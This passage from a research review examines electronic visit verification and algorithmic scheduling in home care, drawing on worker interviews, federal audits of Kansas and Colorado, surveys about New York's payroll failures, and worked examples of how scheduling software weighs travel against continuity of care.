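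That difference suggests that much of the harm comes from the pay rule attached to the record. Moore and Hayes also looked at seven councils that had adopted a union charter on ethical care. Only one paid by the minute, and a company working for that council said it made up the shortfall itself to protect workers' pay and keep its staff. The other six rejected payment by the minute as incompatible with ethical care. A council can therefore record when a worker leaves without basing pay on the minutes recorded.

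### Task lists and call centres

The New Zealand apps logged tasks as well as time. Sharon, one of the workers, described a list of activities that appeared when she signed in, with showering split into separate items to tick. Salter and colleagues argue that such a list doesn't account for a client's changing needs or the worker's judgment about them, and leaves out the slow building of a relationship because that is not a task.

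The lists also relied on care plans that could be badly out of date. That morning, Karly had visited a client whose plan was two years old. Sharon's app had no place for clinical notes, so workers wrote them in a folder at the client's house. Workers covering for a colleague could not read the folder before arriving, and office staff rarely if ever reviewed it. Martha and other local workers used a private messaging group to share what they needed to know about each client. The group made up for the lack of a shared record in the app and for the loss of the local office, which had handled this information until a service centre replaced it.

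In the most serious incident in the New Zealand study, a worker named Sarah found a client bleeding after a fall. Previously she would have rung or texted a manager who knew the local clients. Now she had to ring a call centre, and she waited on the line without knowing how badly the client was hurt. Another worker, April, said that her local office no longer had a nurse and that she had nobody to call in an emergency. Salter and colleagues point out that such failures were not directly linked to the apps, but see them as part of the same drive to cut costs, in which apps and call centres replace local managers. An agency that relies on software to run its visits may decide that it needs fewer people to answer calls.

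### Proof and reassurance

Some interviewees valued the record. One client told Miller and colleagues about a 90-year-old neighbour with Alzheimer's disease who could not remember whether his aide had visited. Because of EVV, his daughter at least knew that someone had been there. Others said the system encouraged workers to arrive on time and, when it worked, kept more accurate and secure records than paper. One autistic client, who found talking on the telephone hard, said logging visits by computer had improved her care. She thought she would be "falling apart" if she had to use the telephone version.

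English council staff also saw benefits in monitoring. An officer in Authority B thought it was better for workers because they could prove when they arrived and left, though not "what they did in between". The system also raised an alert when a worker was late or missed a visit, so that the council could step in. It made visits harder to cut short, too. A company manager described workers who left a half-hour call after 20 minutes and clocked in at the next client's house. In such cases, attendance records help people oversee care.

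Minnesota made a similar argument for the geofenced app it launched in June 2022. *Advancing Care Quality with Mobile EVV*, the Minnesota Department of Human Services' own case for the project, presents the geofence as a way to ensure that people receive the care they need. However, a geofence can confirm only that the worker's phone was near the house.

Workers may welcome data about their work when they have some control over it. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (2025) describes a two-month field trial in which home care workers collected their own work data for use in campaigns for better conditions. The workers were more open to sharing it with employers than advocates had expected.

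Electronic visit verification (EVV) often gives workers no control over the record of their hours. Several people told Miller and colleagues that they could not look up past log-ins and log-outs. One worker wrote down each time as the system read it back, and still found that the pay did not match. Workers have difficulty proving their hours with a record that only their employer can read.

### Cameras that could protect or accuse

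In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) asked who benefits from the records that sensors in the home make. In late 2024 they held workshops with 24 American care workers. Eighteen were home aides, all Pacific Islanders who spoke Tongan and English, and six were nursing assistants, who work in care facilities. The workers discussed an imaginary system with sensors around the house, a voice assistant for the client and an app for the worker. In a short film, the system predicts that a client, Mr Jones, is at higher risk of a fall and tells him to sit down. It also alerts his aide, Maria, who leaves the laundry and persuades him to do the balance exercise that the system suggests.

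Several home aides wanted camera recordings as evidence. One said families do not believe aides who report a client's rudeness, and that a recording would settle the matter. Another described racist clients who pinch and hit, and thought these clients would behave better on camera. One aide wanted the system to document her hours so she could ask for a raise.

The same aides feared what a camera might show about them. Two explained that a family or agency could interpret a recording through its own biases and ignore the context. For example, an aide who lets an unsteady client walk to the kitchen alone could look careless to a daughter who doesn't know that the client insists on it. One nursing assistant warned that a worker could be sued if a recording showed negligence.

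Participants redesigned the system with both uses in mind. One aide added a button for logging her own activities, so that her account would accompany the footage. Others proposed a sign that shows when the family is watching, a mute button, and separate cameras for client and worker with different privacy settings. One suggested dummy cameras to improve the client's behaviour without recording anyone. One aide wanted the system to remind workers who neglected their duties before it alerted the family, while two others called such monitoring micromanagement.

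The aides also expected more work and more blame. They expected to have to learn the system, explain it to suspicious clients and take responsibility when it went wrong. One had been blamed in a care facility after she pressed a button on a heated toilet she didn't know how to operate and it burned the client. Green and colleagues recommend that a system that detects a change in a client should state what the aide is expected to do and when to pass the concern on, so that the aide does not have to judge alone what the change means clinically. Many aides also feared for their jobs, and one said that if the technology succeeded, the caregiver would disappear.

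Participants were forecasting the effects of a system that does not exist. The researchers asked for harms as well as benefits and told participants they were free to reject the technology, so the workshops can't show how often a recording would protect an aide or get her into trouble. But participants' fears drew on their own experience, including messages from relatives who criticised how they handled a client.

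### Lost time or lost skill

Interviewees in all three countries said logging took up their time, and many said they had lost discretion over when to leave, where to go or what to do first. In the San Francisco study, much of that discretion had belonged to clients. Eight of the twelve clients hired and managed all their own workers, and they resented no longer being able to ask someone to come an hour later.

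Salter and colleagues go further and argue that the apps contribute to deskilling. Their evidence that workers lose chances to use their skills is reasonable. April said that during the pandemic workers were seeing 10 to 15 different clients a week, most of them strangers, and nobody can judge whether a stranger is "not herself". But staff sickness and rising demand caused much of this disruption, so the app was at most one cause among several.

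None of these researchers tested whether workers had become worse at noticing illness or deciding when to report it. The interviews contain little sign that these skills had faded. Sarah, the worker who waited on the phone to the call centre, described herself as the person who sees clients every day and spots any change in their health.

The New Zealand interviews do contain evidence that some workers never acquired certain skills. Agencies did not pay for time spent on training courses, and several workers believed that schedulers offered better-qualified staff fewer hours because they cost more. Anna had decided to stay at Level 2 of the national care certificate for that reason. Pay rates and tight budgets influenced her decision more than the app on her phone did.

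## Surveys and audits: errors in visit verification and who pays for them

Interviews show how visit records go wrong, but not how often. Federal auditors have checked samples of records in two American states, and campaigners in New York have surveyed workers whose pay depended on a new system. Their evidence covers three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the system marks an honest visit as suspect, and the worker or the agency spends time explaining it. In missed fraud, a false claim goes undetected. Medicaid pays the claim, and the client can use up approved hours without receiving care. In lost pay, a worker isn't paid for work they did. This harms the worker first, and also the client if the worker leaves.

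### What EVV was meant to fix

Congress made electronic visit verification (EVV) compulsory after both spending and prosecutions rose. In its 2019 fact sheet, MACPAC put Medicaid spending on personal care at about $10.9 billion in fiscal year 2012 and $13.3 billion in 2015. Over the same years, indictments of personal care providers and attendants rose by 56 per cent and convictions by 33 per cent. In 2015 personal care made up 12 per cent of the fraud cases investigated by state Medicaid Fraud Control Units. These enforcement figures rise when investigators look harder, so they do not measure how much fraud there was.

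Forecasts of the savings varied widely. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to save $290 million over ten years. For an earlier bill with the same requirements, it assumed that payments would fall by 1 per cent on average, and by little or nothing in some states. Texas estimated 3 to 5 per cent. In South Carolina, the system's supplier estimated 10 per cent at first and 6 to 7 per cent after that.

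The South Carolina estimate included the effect of paying in smaller units of time. Smaller units, such as the English council's payment by the minute, save money without detecting any fraud, and the saving comes out of the agency's income or the worker's pay.

MACPAC also warned that fraud would continue. In one Ohio case, the client ended the visit, but the attendant stayed clocked in until the end of the shift.

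### What auditors found in Kansas and Colorado

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) is auditing how states run these systems in a series of six audits, *Electronic Visit Verification System for Medicaid In-Home Services* (2022). Two are complete, and HHS OIG expects to finish the rest by fiscal year 2028.

HHS OIG began with Kansas, which had run an electronic visit verification (EVV) system since 2012, and published *Kansas's Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* in August 2024. Its *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* followed in July 2026. In both states, the auditors compared a random sample of claim lines, which are single billing entries that may cover one or more visits, with the visit records and other paperwork.

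| | Kansas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2021 to April 2022 | July 2023 to June 2024 |
| Claim lines in the sample | 105 | 160 |
| With at least one EVV problem | 9 | 91 |
| With visits the provider typed in afterwards | 4 | 62 |
| With visits missing from the EVV system | 1 | 17 |
| With alerts that nobody reviewed | 5 | 16 |
| At least partly ineligible for payment | 30 | 39 |
| Estimated share of all claim lines with an EVV problem | 9% | 52% |

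Sampling error does not explain the gap between the two states. At 90 per cent confidence, the Kansas share lies between about 4 and 14 per cent and the Colorado share between about 45 and 60 per cent. Most of the difference comes from manual entries, which Colorado's providers used far more. However, Colorado's 52 per cent is a share of claim lines, not visits. One manually entered visit is enough for a whole line to count as a problem, and one Colorado line covered 58 visits.

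The auditors wrote that manual entries and unreviewed location alerts raise the risk that a visit never took place, but they did not show that these visits were invented. They judged payments ineligible mostly for other reasons. In Kansas, HHS OIG found 20 lines with tasks that the client's service plan did not allow, eight without full background checks on the worker, four with doubtful times and two without a needs assessment. In Colorado, 23 lines lacked proof of a background check and 14 billed for too many units of time.

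One Kansas worker had recorded preparing a meal for a client whose plan did not include meals. HHS OIG recommended that the software compare the tasks on a claim with the plan, and in March 2026 it closed that recommendation as implemented. The change should stop some improper billing, but it also gives a worker who makes lunch for a client who has stopped cooking a reason not to record the meal. The record would then lack the one entry that would have shown the client's decline.

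Some Colorado records looked sound but were wrong. For 55 lines, the state's data warehouse had entered the client's home address although the visit record gave no location. In another case, five days of app records placed a named attendant at the client's house, but a different attendant had signed the timesheets. The provider explained that the first attendant had car trouble and the second had filled in. The EVV data therefore suggested that the client saw the same person all week. Such an error could mislead a coordinator checking who last saw the client, or a developer using the record to measure continuity of care.

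The records also contained false alarms. Seventeen lines, all handled by one payroll company, carried a code for an incorrect location even though the phone's location matched the client's home. The company's process had also replaced the original notes with "Record moved to paid status in EVV system". Colorado officials blamed an outdated process that flagged visits unnecessarily. A worker asked months later to explain one of those visits could not have pointed to her original note.

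Colorado disputed most of the findings. In the Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2026), state officials said that Colorado had adopted EVV early and that federal officials had held up its rollout as a model. HHS OIG wants the state to refund an estimated $8.0 million and to work out with federal officials whether it must return up to $45.7 million more. The larger amount concerns clients who hire their own workers, because none of the 50 timesheets sampled for them listed the tasks done. Colorado had believed its agreement with the federal government exempted them.

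### Missed visits

The main safety benefit claimed for EVV is that it can raise an alert when a care worker doesn't arrive. MACPAC cited a software vendor for this use. Federal guidance also asked states to consider alerts for clients who direct their own care and are not receiving the hours they need.

Software can flag a missed visit only if it has the schedule. Kansas did not require providers to enter their schedules in the EVV system, and HHS OIG found that all 105 sampled lines carried an alert because the visit did not match a scheduled one.

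Putting an alert on every record also made the useful alerts harder to notice. Many Kansas providers told the auditors that they approved claims in bulk unless a critical alert blocked payment. Five of the sampled lines had alerts that should have been reviewed, such as one for a check-in away from the client's home, but nobody had reviewed them. HHS OIG asked the state to require scheduling or have the pointless alert removed, and now lists that recommendation as implemented.

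Colorado's system has a "no show" alert, which providers must resolve before a visit counts as verified. Resolving it can mean correcting the record days later, which does not help a client who missed her breakfast and tablets.

Neither audit could measure the safety benefit of the alerts, because both sampled services that Medicaid had already paid for, which excluded missed visits that nobody billed. A test would need to start from scheduled visits and compare how many were missed, and how long clients waited for someone to come, with and without the alerts. Without such a test, the case for the alerts rests on accounts like those of the English council staff who used them to step in when a worker was late.

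The pool also excluded visits for which the system denied payment, so the auditors could estimate how much Medicaid overpaid but not how much workers lost.

### New York in 2025

New York's Consumer Directed Personal Assistance Program lets people on Medicaid hire their own care worker, who may be a relative. The client supervises the worker, while a company called a fiscal intermediary handles wages and tax. On 1 April 2025, Public Partnerships LLC (PPL) replaced the state's many intermediaries under a four-year state contract worth $1 billion. The change affected 280,000 clients and 425,000 workers.

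Workers record their hours through an app called Time4Care or by telephone, and clients approve them. Ebadolahi's *How Public Partnerships LLC Has Jeopardized Home Care Workers and Consumers*, written for the American non-profit Upturn, analyses six online surveys that the advocacy group Caring Majority Rising ran in the first nine months.

| Survey | Dates in 2025 | Respondents | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
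| 1 | 10–12 April | 327 | 45% of workers could not clock in and out, and 15% could only sometimes; 70% of respondents went unpaid on the first pay day |
| 2 | 17–21 April | 477 | 57% unpaid on the second pay day; 72% of workers bought fewer groceries |
| 3 | 25–28 April | 492 | 49% unpaid on the third pay day; 11% paid in part |
| 4 | 2–5 May | 401 | 33% of workers had missed a phone payment |
| 5 | 14–21 May, or August | 233 | 55% of workers had not received pay for all their hours |
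| 6 | 17 November–8 December | 339 | 44% of workers reported financial hardship; 33% had worked more unpaid hours |

The advocacy group recruited respondents through social media, text messages, and emails to its contacts and partner organisations. People with missing pay had the most reason to answer. The first survey included about 255 workers, so the 45 per cent who could not clock in were roughly 115 people. Their answers show that the failure was real and affected more than a few households, but the 45 per cent rate cannot be extrapolated to the full 425,000. Ebadolahi acknowledges that survey data are partial and presents the results as a record of hardship. She also argues that the state should end PPL's sole control of the programme.

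The fall from 70 to 57 to 49 per cent is probably more reliable than any one of the three figures, because the group recruited respondents in much the same way each time. Workers whose pay had arrived had less reason to answer the later surveys, so the true improvement may have been faster than these figures show.

In PPL's fourth week, according to Ebadolahi, the company paid 165,000 of 425,000 workers. That figure does not depend on who answered a survey, but the other 260,000 were not necessarily all owed pay, because some may have had no shifts that week.

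Ebadolahi's main text dates the fifth survey to August, three months after the fourth, but her notes and the comments she quotes from it date it to 14–21 May. May seems likely, in which case the 55 per cent figure describes the second month of the new system and is not evidence that the problem lasted through the summer. Only 18 per cent of the Spanish-speaking workers who answered the survey had received pay for all their hours.

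Respondents described how hours went missing. One worker in Rochester tried nine times to log out, which took 15 minutes. In November a client in Brooklyn said it could still take a worker up to 12 tries to clock in. One client, whose hands barely worked, sometimes pressed "reject" instead of "approve" and could not undo it, which could cost her worker a day's wages. Workers who lost wages and then could not pay their phone bills risked being unable to clock in and losing more wages.

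Some errors also favoured workers. One worker clocked in at 4:59 and out at 9:01 and received five hours' pay for about four hours' work. She found that her payslip showed 16 hours a week, although her client was approved for 14, and asked whether PPL was billing Medicaid for the difference. Several others had clocked in honestly but feared that the software's rounding amounted to Medicaid fraud.

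These failures also affected clients. A worker in Marion described working unpaid beyond the approved hours to clean a client with incontinence, because leaving the client dirty could damage the skin and lead to a hospital stay. Another client had already lost one worker, and three more were about to leave. Some clients left the programme for ordinary agency care so that their workers would be paid. A lawyer who was also a care worker reported calls from families who could not keep staff and now wanted a nursing home place. A client whose long-standing worker leaves also loses the person most likely to notice when she isn't her usual self.

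PPL's programme page, *NY Consumer Directed Personal Assistance Program (CDPAP)*, is much more positive, reporting that visitors to its seven offices rated its specialists 4.95 out of 5 and that 98 per cent said staff had fully resolved their inquiry. These respondents are no more typical than the campaigners' contacts, since they had managed to book an appointment and reach a member of staff. The ratings also measure the help visitors received with a problem, not how often the app or payroll went wrong.

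PPL's page also includes a federal court-authorised notice of a class action settlement. Workers whom PPL paid for services in New York City, Long Island or Westchester County between March 2025 and April 2026 may qualify for money. The settlement compensates workers without a trial, so it does not establish how many hours went unpaid or why.

Better figures would have to come from PPL's own payroll. Ebadolahi supports a bill, the Home Care Transparency Act, that would require PPL to report quarterly on late and unpaid wages, customer service wait times, and how many of the clients approved for care receive it.

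### When a correction counts against the worker

In 2026 PPL added a scorecard to its app, showing what percentage of shifts comply with EVV rules. PPL calls it an educational tool. Submitting time after a shift has ended lowers the score, and so does editing a saved entry, because "editing an entry makes it non-EVV compliant". If the cause is beyond the worker's control, such as a delayed approval of the client's hours, PPL expects the score to recover once the problem is resolved.

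The score may have consequences. PPL warns in its *CDPAP Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) & Timekeeping Rules* that it may delay payment when workers break the rules, and that continuing problems could affect their ability to work in the programme. The rules don't specify how many edited shifts would be too many.

Suppose a worker should finish at two o'clock, stays with a dizzy client until 2:40 and forgets to clock out until 3:15. Correcting the time to 2:40 makes the record accurate but the shift non-compliant. If she leaves it alone, the record is wrong by 35 minutes but the shift counts towards a good score. The Ohio attendant who stayed clocked in after the client ended the visit would also have scored well on such a scorecard.

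Manual entries are still worth watching because a provider can type in a visit that never happened. Colorado auditors found a client whose 185 visit records over a year were all manual. In Kansas, one client had 29 unexplained manual entries in a month. Other manual entries had ordinary causes. Kansas providers noted that the clock-in feature was down, the app was not working, or a worker's phone had run out of minutes.

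In its *Ohio Focused Program Integrity Review Final Report* (2026), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) encouraged Ohio to investigate providers with an unusually high number of visits entered or adjusted by hand. The Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026) quotes the same advice to Maine. HHS OIG has gone further and asked Colorado to limit how often providers may use manual entries. That recommendation was still open when HHS OIG last updated its list of recommendations.

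The advice is for providers, not individual workers. But an agency that wants to avoid an investigation will ask its workers to make fewer corrections, and the easiest way to do that is to leave small errors uncorrected.

The share of honest workers among those flagged by such a search depends on how common fraud is. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 20 of 1,000 workers bill for visits they never make. Suppose also that 16 of those 20 have an unusual number of manual entries, and so do 15 per cent of the honest workers, because of old phones, poor signal or clients who need help when the worker is clocking in. The search flags 16 fraudulent workers and 147 honest ones, so only about one in ten flagged workers bills for visits they never make.

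Cheats can adapt more easily than honest workers, who still have the same phones. If half of the 16 cheats learn to clock in on time from outside the client's house, only eight of the 155 flagged workers are cheats, or about one in 19.

A fairer search would give more weight to what each correction changed. An edit that reduces the billed time is unlikely to be fraud. Edits by many workers on the same morning point to a failure of the app, which the company's logs could confirm. The client can often say whether the worker stayed. These checks require a system that keeps the original entry, the correction and the reason together, and an investigator who reads the reason before interpreting the number.

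### The 2026 fraud drive

These rules have tightened while the federal government has made home care a priority in its campaign against Medicaid fraud. In July 2026 the Trump administration froze more than $1 billion in payments to California and Minnesota, according to KOA's *Trump Freezes Over $1 Billion In Medicaid Payments* (2026). The freeze covered California's In-Home Supportive Services, which pays for care at home, and Minnesota claims that officials had flagged. Minnesota had launched its geofenced EVV app four years earlier.

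Fraud does occur in home care. *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, describes EVV as one of the tools that federal and state governments added because they recognise a higher risk of fraud in home care. But the rules on edited entries apply to every worker in New York's programme, whether or not anyone suspects them of fraud.

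KFF's *States' Use of Program Integrity Tools in Medicaid Home Care*, published on 5 October 2026, reports the results of its latest survey of the officials who run Medicaid home care in all 50 states and the District of Columbia (KFF, *Medicaid Home Care/HCBS Survey*). These officials can report which checks their state uses, but they are badly placed to know how many honest visits those checks reject or how many hours workers were never paid for, since a worker who gives up on a disputed entry may leave no complaint. Those figures would have to come from surveys of workers and from payroll records.

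States are also extending EVV to people it previously left out. Colorado ended its exemption for caregivers who live with the person they look after in November 2026, Wood (2026) reported for a local television station in *Parent caregivers worry about an uncertain future*. The state also cut some home care services, and expected the changes together to save more than $50 million. Many of the affected caregivers are parents of disabled children. Location data can do little to verify their work, because a parent's phone is in the same house whether the parent is giving care or asleep. The system has to rely on the times the parent enters, and a parent who helps a child at three in the morning may not record it until hours later.

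## Field studies of algorithmic scheduling

Algorithmic scheduling determines which worker is sent to a visit, and electronic visit verification (EVV) records whether the worker turned up. Most of the field evidence on algorithmic scheduling comes from interviews, and the complaints in them are easier to judge with some knowledge of how the software builds a schedule.

### How the software builds a schedule

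Mathematicians have worked since the 1950s on finding the cheapest routes for a fleet of delivery vans. Home care scheduling is a version of the same problem, with workers in place of vans and visits in place of deliveries. Each visit has an address, a length and a time window, such as 8:00 to 9:30 for a client who needs help getting out of bed. It may also require a skill, such as using a hoist. The software stores each worker's starting point, working hours and qualifications, along with estimated travel times between addresses. ShiftCare's *Non-Medical Home Care Staffing Shortages and AI-Powered Scheduling*, a software vendor's account of its own field, also lists client and worker preferences and the number of hours each client may receive.

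Some rules are hard limits, which no schedule may break:

- Every visit goes to a worker with the skills it requires.
- The visit starts within its time window.
- The worker has time to finish one visit and travel to the next.
- Nobody works longer than the law or their contract allows.

Thousands of schedules may satisfy these limits. The software gives each schedule a cost and searches for the lowest. A simple version of the cost might be:

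*cost = travel minutes + overtime charge + charge for each uncovered visit + charge for each visit by an unfamiliar worker*

The software can add up driving time, overtime and the use of unfamiliar workers only if they share a unit, so somebody has to decide how many minutes of driving are equivalent to an hour of overtime or to sending an unfamiliar worker. The penalty for an uncovered visit is normally so large that the software leaves a client without care only when it has no workable alternative.

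Scheduling software rarely tries every possible schedule, because one worker could make ten visits in more than 3.6 million orders. A common method starts from a workable schedule, tries swapping visits between workers and keeps the swaps that lower the cost.

Scheduling software can treat a client's preference as a fixed rule or as one factor to weigh against others, such as driving time. Suppose a woman wants only female workers to wash her. If her preference is a rule and no woman is free, the software leaves the visit uncovered and alerts the office. If it is a weighted factor, the software sends a man whenever that saves enough driving. A table in Teambridge's *AI Caregiver Matching in 2026*, another vendor's page, contrasts manual matching, where preferences about pets, gender and language sit on a "sticky note", with AI matching, where they become a "weighted scoring factor". A sticky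 note is easy to lose, but a coordinator who reads it may treat the preference as a rule.

Much of what vendors sell as AI scheduling is optimisation of this kind and does not learn from data. In the 14 primary studies covered by the review *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, researchers mostly used machine learning to forecast demand and staffing, and optimisation to build the rosters. Some home care products do learn. ShiftMatch.AI, according to the vendor page *For Agencies*, learns how workers and coordinators behave and offers shifts to the workers most likely to accept them. That fills shifts quickly, but the worker most likely to accept may not know the client. For example, a regular worker who turned down two Sundays because she had no childcare might drop down the list for a client she has looked after for years.

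### What a familiar worker is worth

Suppose a client's regular worker is a 20-minute drive away, while a worker who has never met her is 8 minutes away. Sending the unfamiliar worker saves 12 minutes. Whether the software makes the swap depends on how heavily it penalizes a change of worker.

| Worker sent | Travel | Continuity charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular worker | 20 | 0 | 20 |
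| Unfamiliar worker, charge set at 10 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Unfamiliar worker, charge set at 15 | 8 | 15 | 23 |

If the scheduler adds a 10-minute penalty for sending an unfamiliar worker, that worker still has the lower total and gets the visit. If the penalty is 15 minutes, the regular worker keeps it. The client's needs are the same in both cases. Whoever sets the penalty has made a care decision, even if the setting looks technical or is a default that the agency never changed.

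Suppose, for illustration, that one visit in 200 involves a real change in the client's health, and that a familiar worker notices 70 per cent of such changes while an unfamiliar one notices 50 per cent. There would be five changes in every 1,000 visits, and unfamiliar workers would miss one more of them than familiar workers would. If the scheduler adds a 10-minute penalty to each visit by an unfamiliar worker, the agency is in effect accepting that extra miss to save 10,000 minutes of driving, or about 167 hours. With a 15-minute penalty, the figure is 250 hours. An agency that has never estimated the difference between familiar and unfamiliar workers is still making this trade-off, without knowing how many missed changes it is accepting.

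A very high charge would also be a mistake. If an agency with 200 visits a day swaps 20 of them and saves 12 minutes on each, it frees four hours, enough for about five more 45-minute visits. If the clients who get those visits would otherwise have seen nobody, the swaps strengthen the human check, because even a stranger can see that someone has fallen.

The software's definition of a familiar worker can matter as much as the size of the penalty for sending an unfamiliar one. If anyone who visited in the past month counts as familiar, a new worker's first visit is penalized, but the software can send her again that week without penalty. Within a few weeks the client may have five "familiar" workers, none of whom has visited often enough to know how the client usually walks. A penalty that rises with each additional worker the client sees in a month would prevent this. Visit counts are still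 a rough guide, because a worker can come 30 times and barely speak to the client.

Continuity also has a downside for workers. Supervisors interviewed for *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* wanted a balanced mix of patients, so that the same employees did not always get the complex cases. Participants from outpatient care also wanted fair workloads and start times. A high penalty for breaking continuity works against this, because it keeps sending the same person to the client who shouts or needs heavy lifting. If that worker burns out and resigns, the client loses the continuity the penalty was meant to protect.

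Teambridge's *Same-Day Caregiver Reassignments Without Care Plan Mismatches* puts staff turnover in American home care at 75 per cent in 2024, and reports that about 70 per cent of new recruits leave within 100 days. Help at Home's *Connecting home care* advertises an average relationship of four years between its workers and their clients. Both companies have a commercial interest, but the figures need not conflict. Turnover counts the same post again each time a recruit leaves, while a smaller group of workers may stay with the same clients for years. An agency could therefore have many lasting relationships and also many clients whose workers keep changing, and an average would hide the second group.

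### The coordinator's memory

Teambridge's table also contrasts the "scheduler's memory" of who has visited a client with a "continuity score". The score will be more complete than a coordinator's memory of dates, but coordinators also remember why things happened. A coordinator may know that a client accepted a worker only after the client's daughter sat in on the first two visits, or that two workers on neighbouring routes no longer speak to each other. She may move a visit because a worker sounded uneasy on the phone. Much of this is relational tacit knowledge that she could explain if asked, but the software usually has no field for it.

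NIHR ARC West, an English research body studying how to match care workers to people with dementia, says that care managers and leaders of small teams can do this well from memory, but that a computer can do it better and faster for large providers. It also says that existing apps either help people find a suitable worker or build schedules, but none does both. Vendors such as ShiftCare now advertise both together, so that gap may be closing. The project also says that the designers of earlier apps did not work with the people who would use them.

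HHAeXchange's *Why We Built CareMatch* describes a division of labour between the software and the coordinator. The software suggests workers based on availability, compatibility, location, skills and language, and can confirm the shift. The coordinator manages the relationship and steps in "when it's not a straightforward situation". Those situations can be hard to recognise. A swap that looks routine might send a stranger to a client who came home from hospital the day before. Nobody will step in unless someone has recorded the discharge or the coordinator reviews routine swaps.

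Same-day replacements show the problem most clearly. Teambridge describes a visit that counts as covered and passes electronic verification, although the worker has no dementia training and spends two hours with a client who becomes distressed in the evening. In another example, a worker who isn't certified to use a hoist improvises a transfer. Software should prevent both if the skill is a hard limit and the records are up to date, while a coordinator with ten minutes to fill a slot might not. Software therefore works best with requirements that somebody has written down.

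Scheduling by hand can also be bad for clients. *‘You can’t just put somebody in a situation with no armour’*, an ethnography of home care for people with dementia, describes office staff constantly ringing and texting workers to find cover for sick colleagues. One worker, Amy, answered such a call while washing a client, Beth, and kept washing her as she discussed the shift. Beth said nothing. A worker on the phone can easily miss a new bruise. Another client with dementia complained that visitors due at 10 in the morning came at 11 at night. Software that found cover by sending a message for workers to read between visits would have avoided the call during Beth's wash.

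### Workers who did not know

Solano-Kamaiko, Tan, Ming and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 home care workers, agency staff and worker advocates about AI. The workers did not know that AI was already part of their jobs, mainly through the systems agencies use to match them to shifts. They also did not understand how AI works or how agencies could use their data. Participants feared for workers' autonomy and income, and feared that workers would take the blame for AI mistakes and have to prove that the AI was wrong.

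Agency staff knew more about the systems but did not necessarily examine them. In *AI is reshaping home care, but most workers don’t know it* (2025), a news report on the study, Solano-Kamaiko says that most "assumed the systems were trustworthy simply because they worked efficiently". Efficiency might mean that every shift was filled by five o'clock, which would not show whether some workers kept getting the distant clients or the short visits. Researchers warn that such tools can reproduce bias against the women, immigrants and people of colour who make up most of the workforce.

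The 22 interviews cover three groups, so they include few workers and cannot show what share of American home care workers know about shift matching. The fears about blame are predictions, but they fit the pattern that Kawakami and colleagues called unwarranted blame in their work on AI failure loops. Workers who don't know about the system face a much heavier burden of proof.

A worker whose hours fall from 35 to 22 a week would need to know several things to show that the software caused it: which workers it considered for each visit, what penalties it gave them and whether the agency had changed a penalty. The agency and vendor hold all of this information. If she doesn't know that software matches workers to shifts, she will probably blame the coordinator or assume that a client complained. A client who wants her regular worker back has the same difficulty, because the coordinator who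 takes the call may not know why the software moved the visit.

Agencies could remove much of this burden by briefly logging the workers considered for each swap, the costs and any change a coordinator made. Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues report that participants wanted regulation and democratic control over how agencies deploy AI. Solano-Kamaiko also argues that workers need to learn how a system applies to their own job more than how AI works in general. For scheduling, this could start with telling a worker that software assigned her shifts and whom to call about them.

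### Apps in place of managers

Some companies have gone further and moved most contact between workers and the office into an app. Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions at platform companies, summarizes the change as AI "eating the managers". It describes apps for elder care workers in the United States that process documents, reschedule shifts and track the worker's location. The apps notify a worker if she is too far from her next client to arrive on time. They also prompt workers to carry out wellness surveys with clients and record the answers.

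The late-arrival notice is useful to a worker stuck in traffic and to the client waiting for her. It could also reach a worker who has stayed with her previous client because he is short of breath. The app has her location and her next appointment, but not the reason she stayed. A coordinator who rang to ask why she was late would have heard about the breathing, so the call was part of human oversight even though its purpose was to check punctuality.

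A wellness survey can make up for some of this loss, since every worker gets questions about the client at a regular time. It works as a check only if someone reads the answers and acts on them. If the survey arrives when a worker is already late, she may tick whichever boxes are quickest.

*Regimes of socio-technical control in Spanish care platform work* (Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo, 2026) maps 34 platforms for care and domestic work and draws on interviews with 22 workers, 16 of them born in Latin America. It identifies three business models, which offer very different prospects for continuity.

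| Model | How workers get clients | Control over the worker | Likely effect on continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Workers pay to contact families, who choose them | Public reviews and profile rankings | Depends on the family |
| On-demand platform | Software allocates short jobs | Ratings, recommended prices, location tracking | Weak |
| Digital agency | Staff select workers, partly with software, and families hire them | Private references and the agency's discretion | Stronger |

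The last column is an inference from how the platforms work, because the researchers studied workers' autonomy and security and did not measure continuity. On-demand platforms had the most algorithmic control. One worker stopped receiving offers after she raised her price. Another said of the ratings that "stars do not feed me, but if I don't have them, I don't exist". Some platforms ranked workers from bronze to diamond and took a larger cut from the lowest-ranked.

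Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo also list factors that earlier research found in platform ranking algorithms, including ratings, distance, price, reply speed and how often a worker accepts jobs. They cite the argument that these factors reveal what the designers value. The continuity charge is an example of this in home care. A ranking based on reply speed rewards workers who check their phones during visits.

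In Spain, the on-demand model is used mostly for cleaning, while digital agencies dominate elder care. The agencies' workers had contracts and steadier jobs, but little say. One agency deactivated a worker after its own supervisors failed to coordinate. Another worker had days off in her contract, but the family made her work them. Human managers were responsible in both cases, and the workers still had nobody reliable to complain to. The interviews, for which the researchers paid €40 each, are good evidence of how each model can go wrong, but they can't show how many workers are affected.

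### A hospital case: Timpani

The most detailed public dispute over AI scheduling concerns hospital nurses. Unlike home care workers, who are usually alone, these nurses have colleagues and doctors in the building even when their ward is understaffed. HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed its Timpani scheduling system with the software company Palantir. HCA describes Timpani as a "rules-based logic algorithm" that produces an automated schedule from many inputs.

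Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the American research institute AI Now, examine Timpani alongside tools for monitoring patients and writing charts. They open with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She works a shift she had asked to have off, because all week she could find nobody able to override the scheduling system. Nurses who took part in the research said that Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row, according to a Bloomberg story in El Financiero, *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). The company told Bloomberg that more than 130 of its hospitals use the system.

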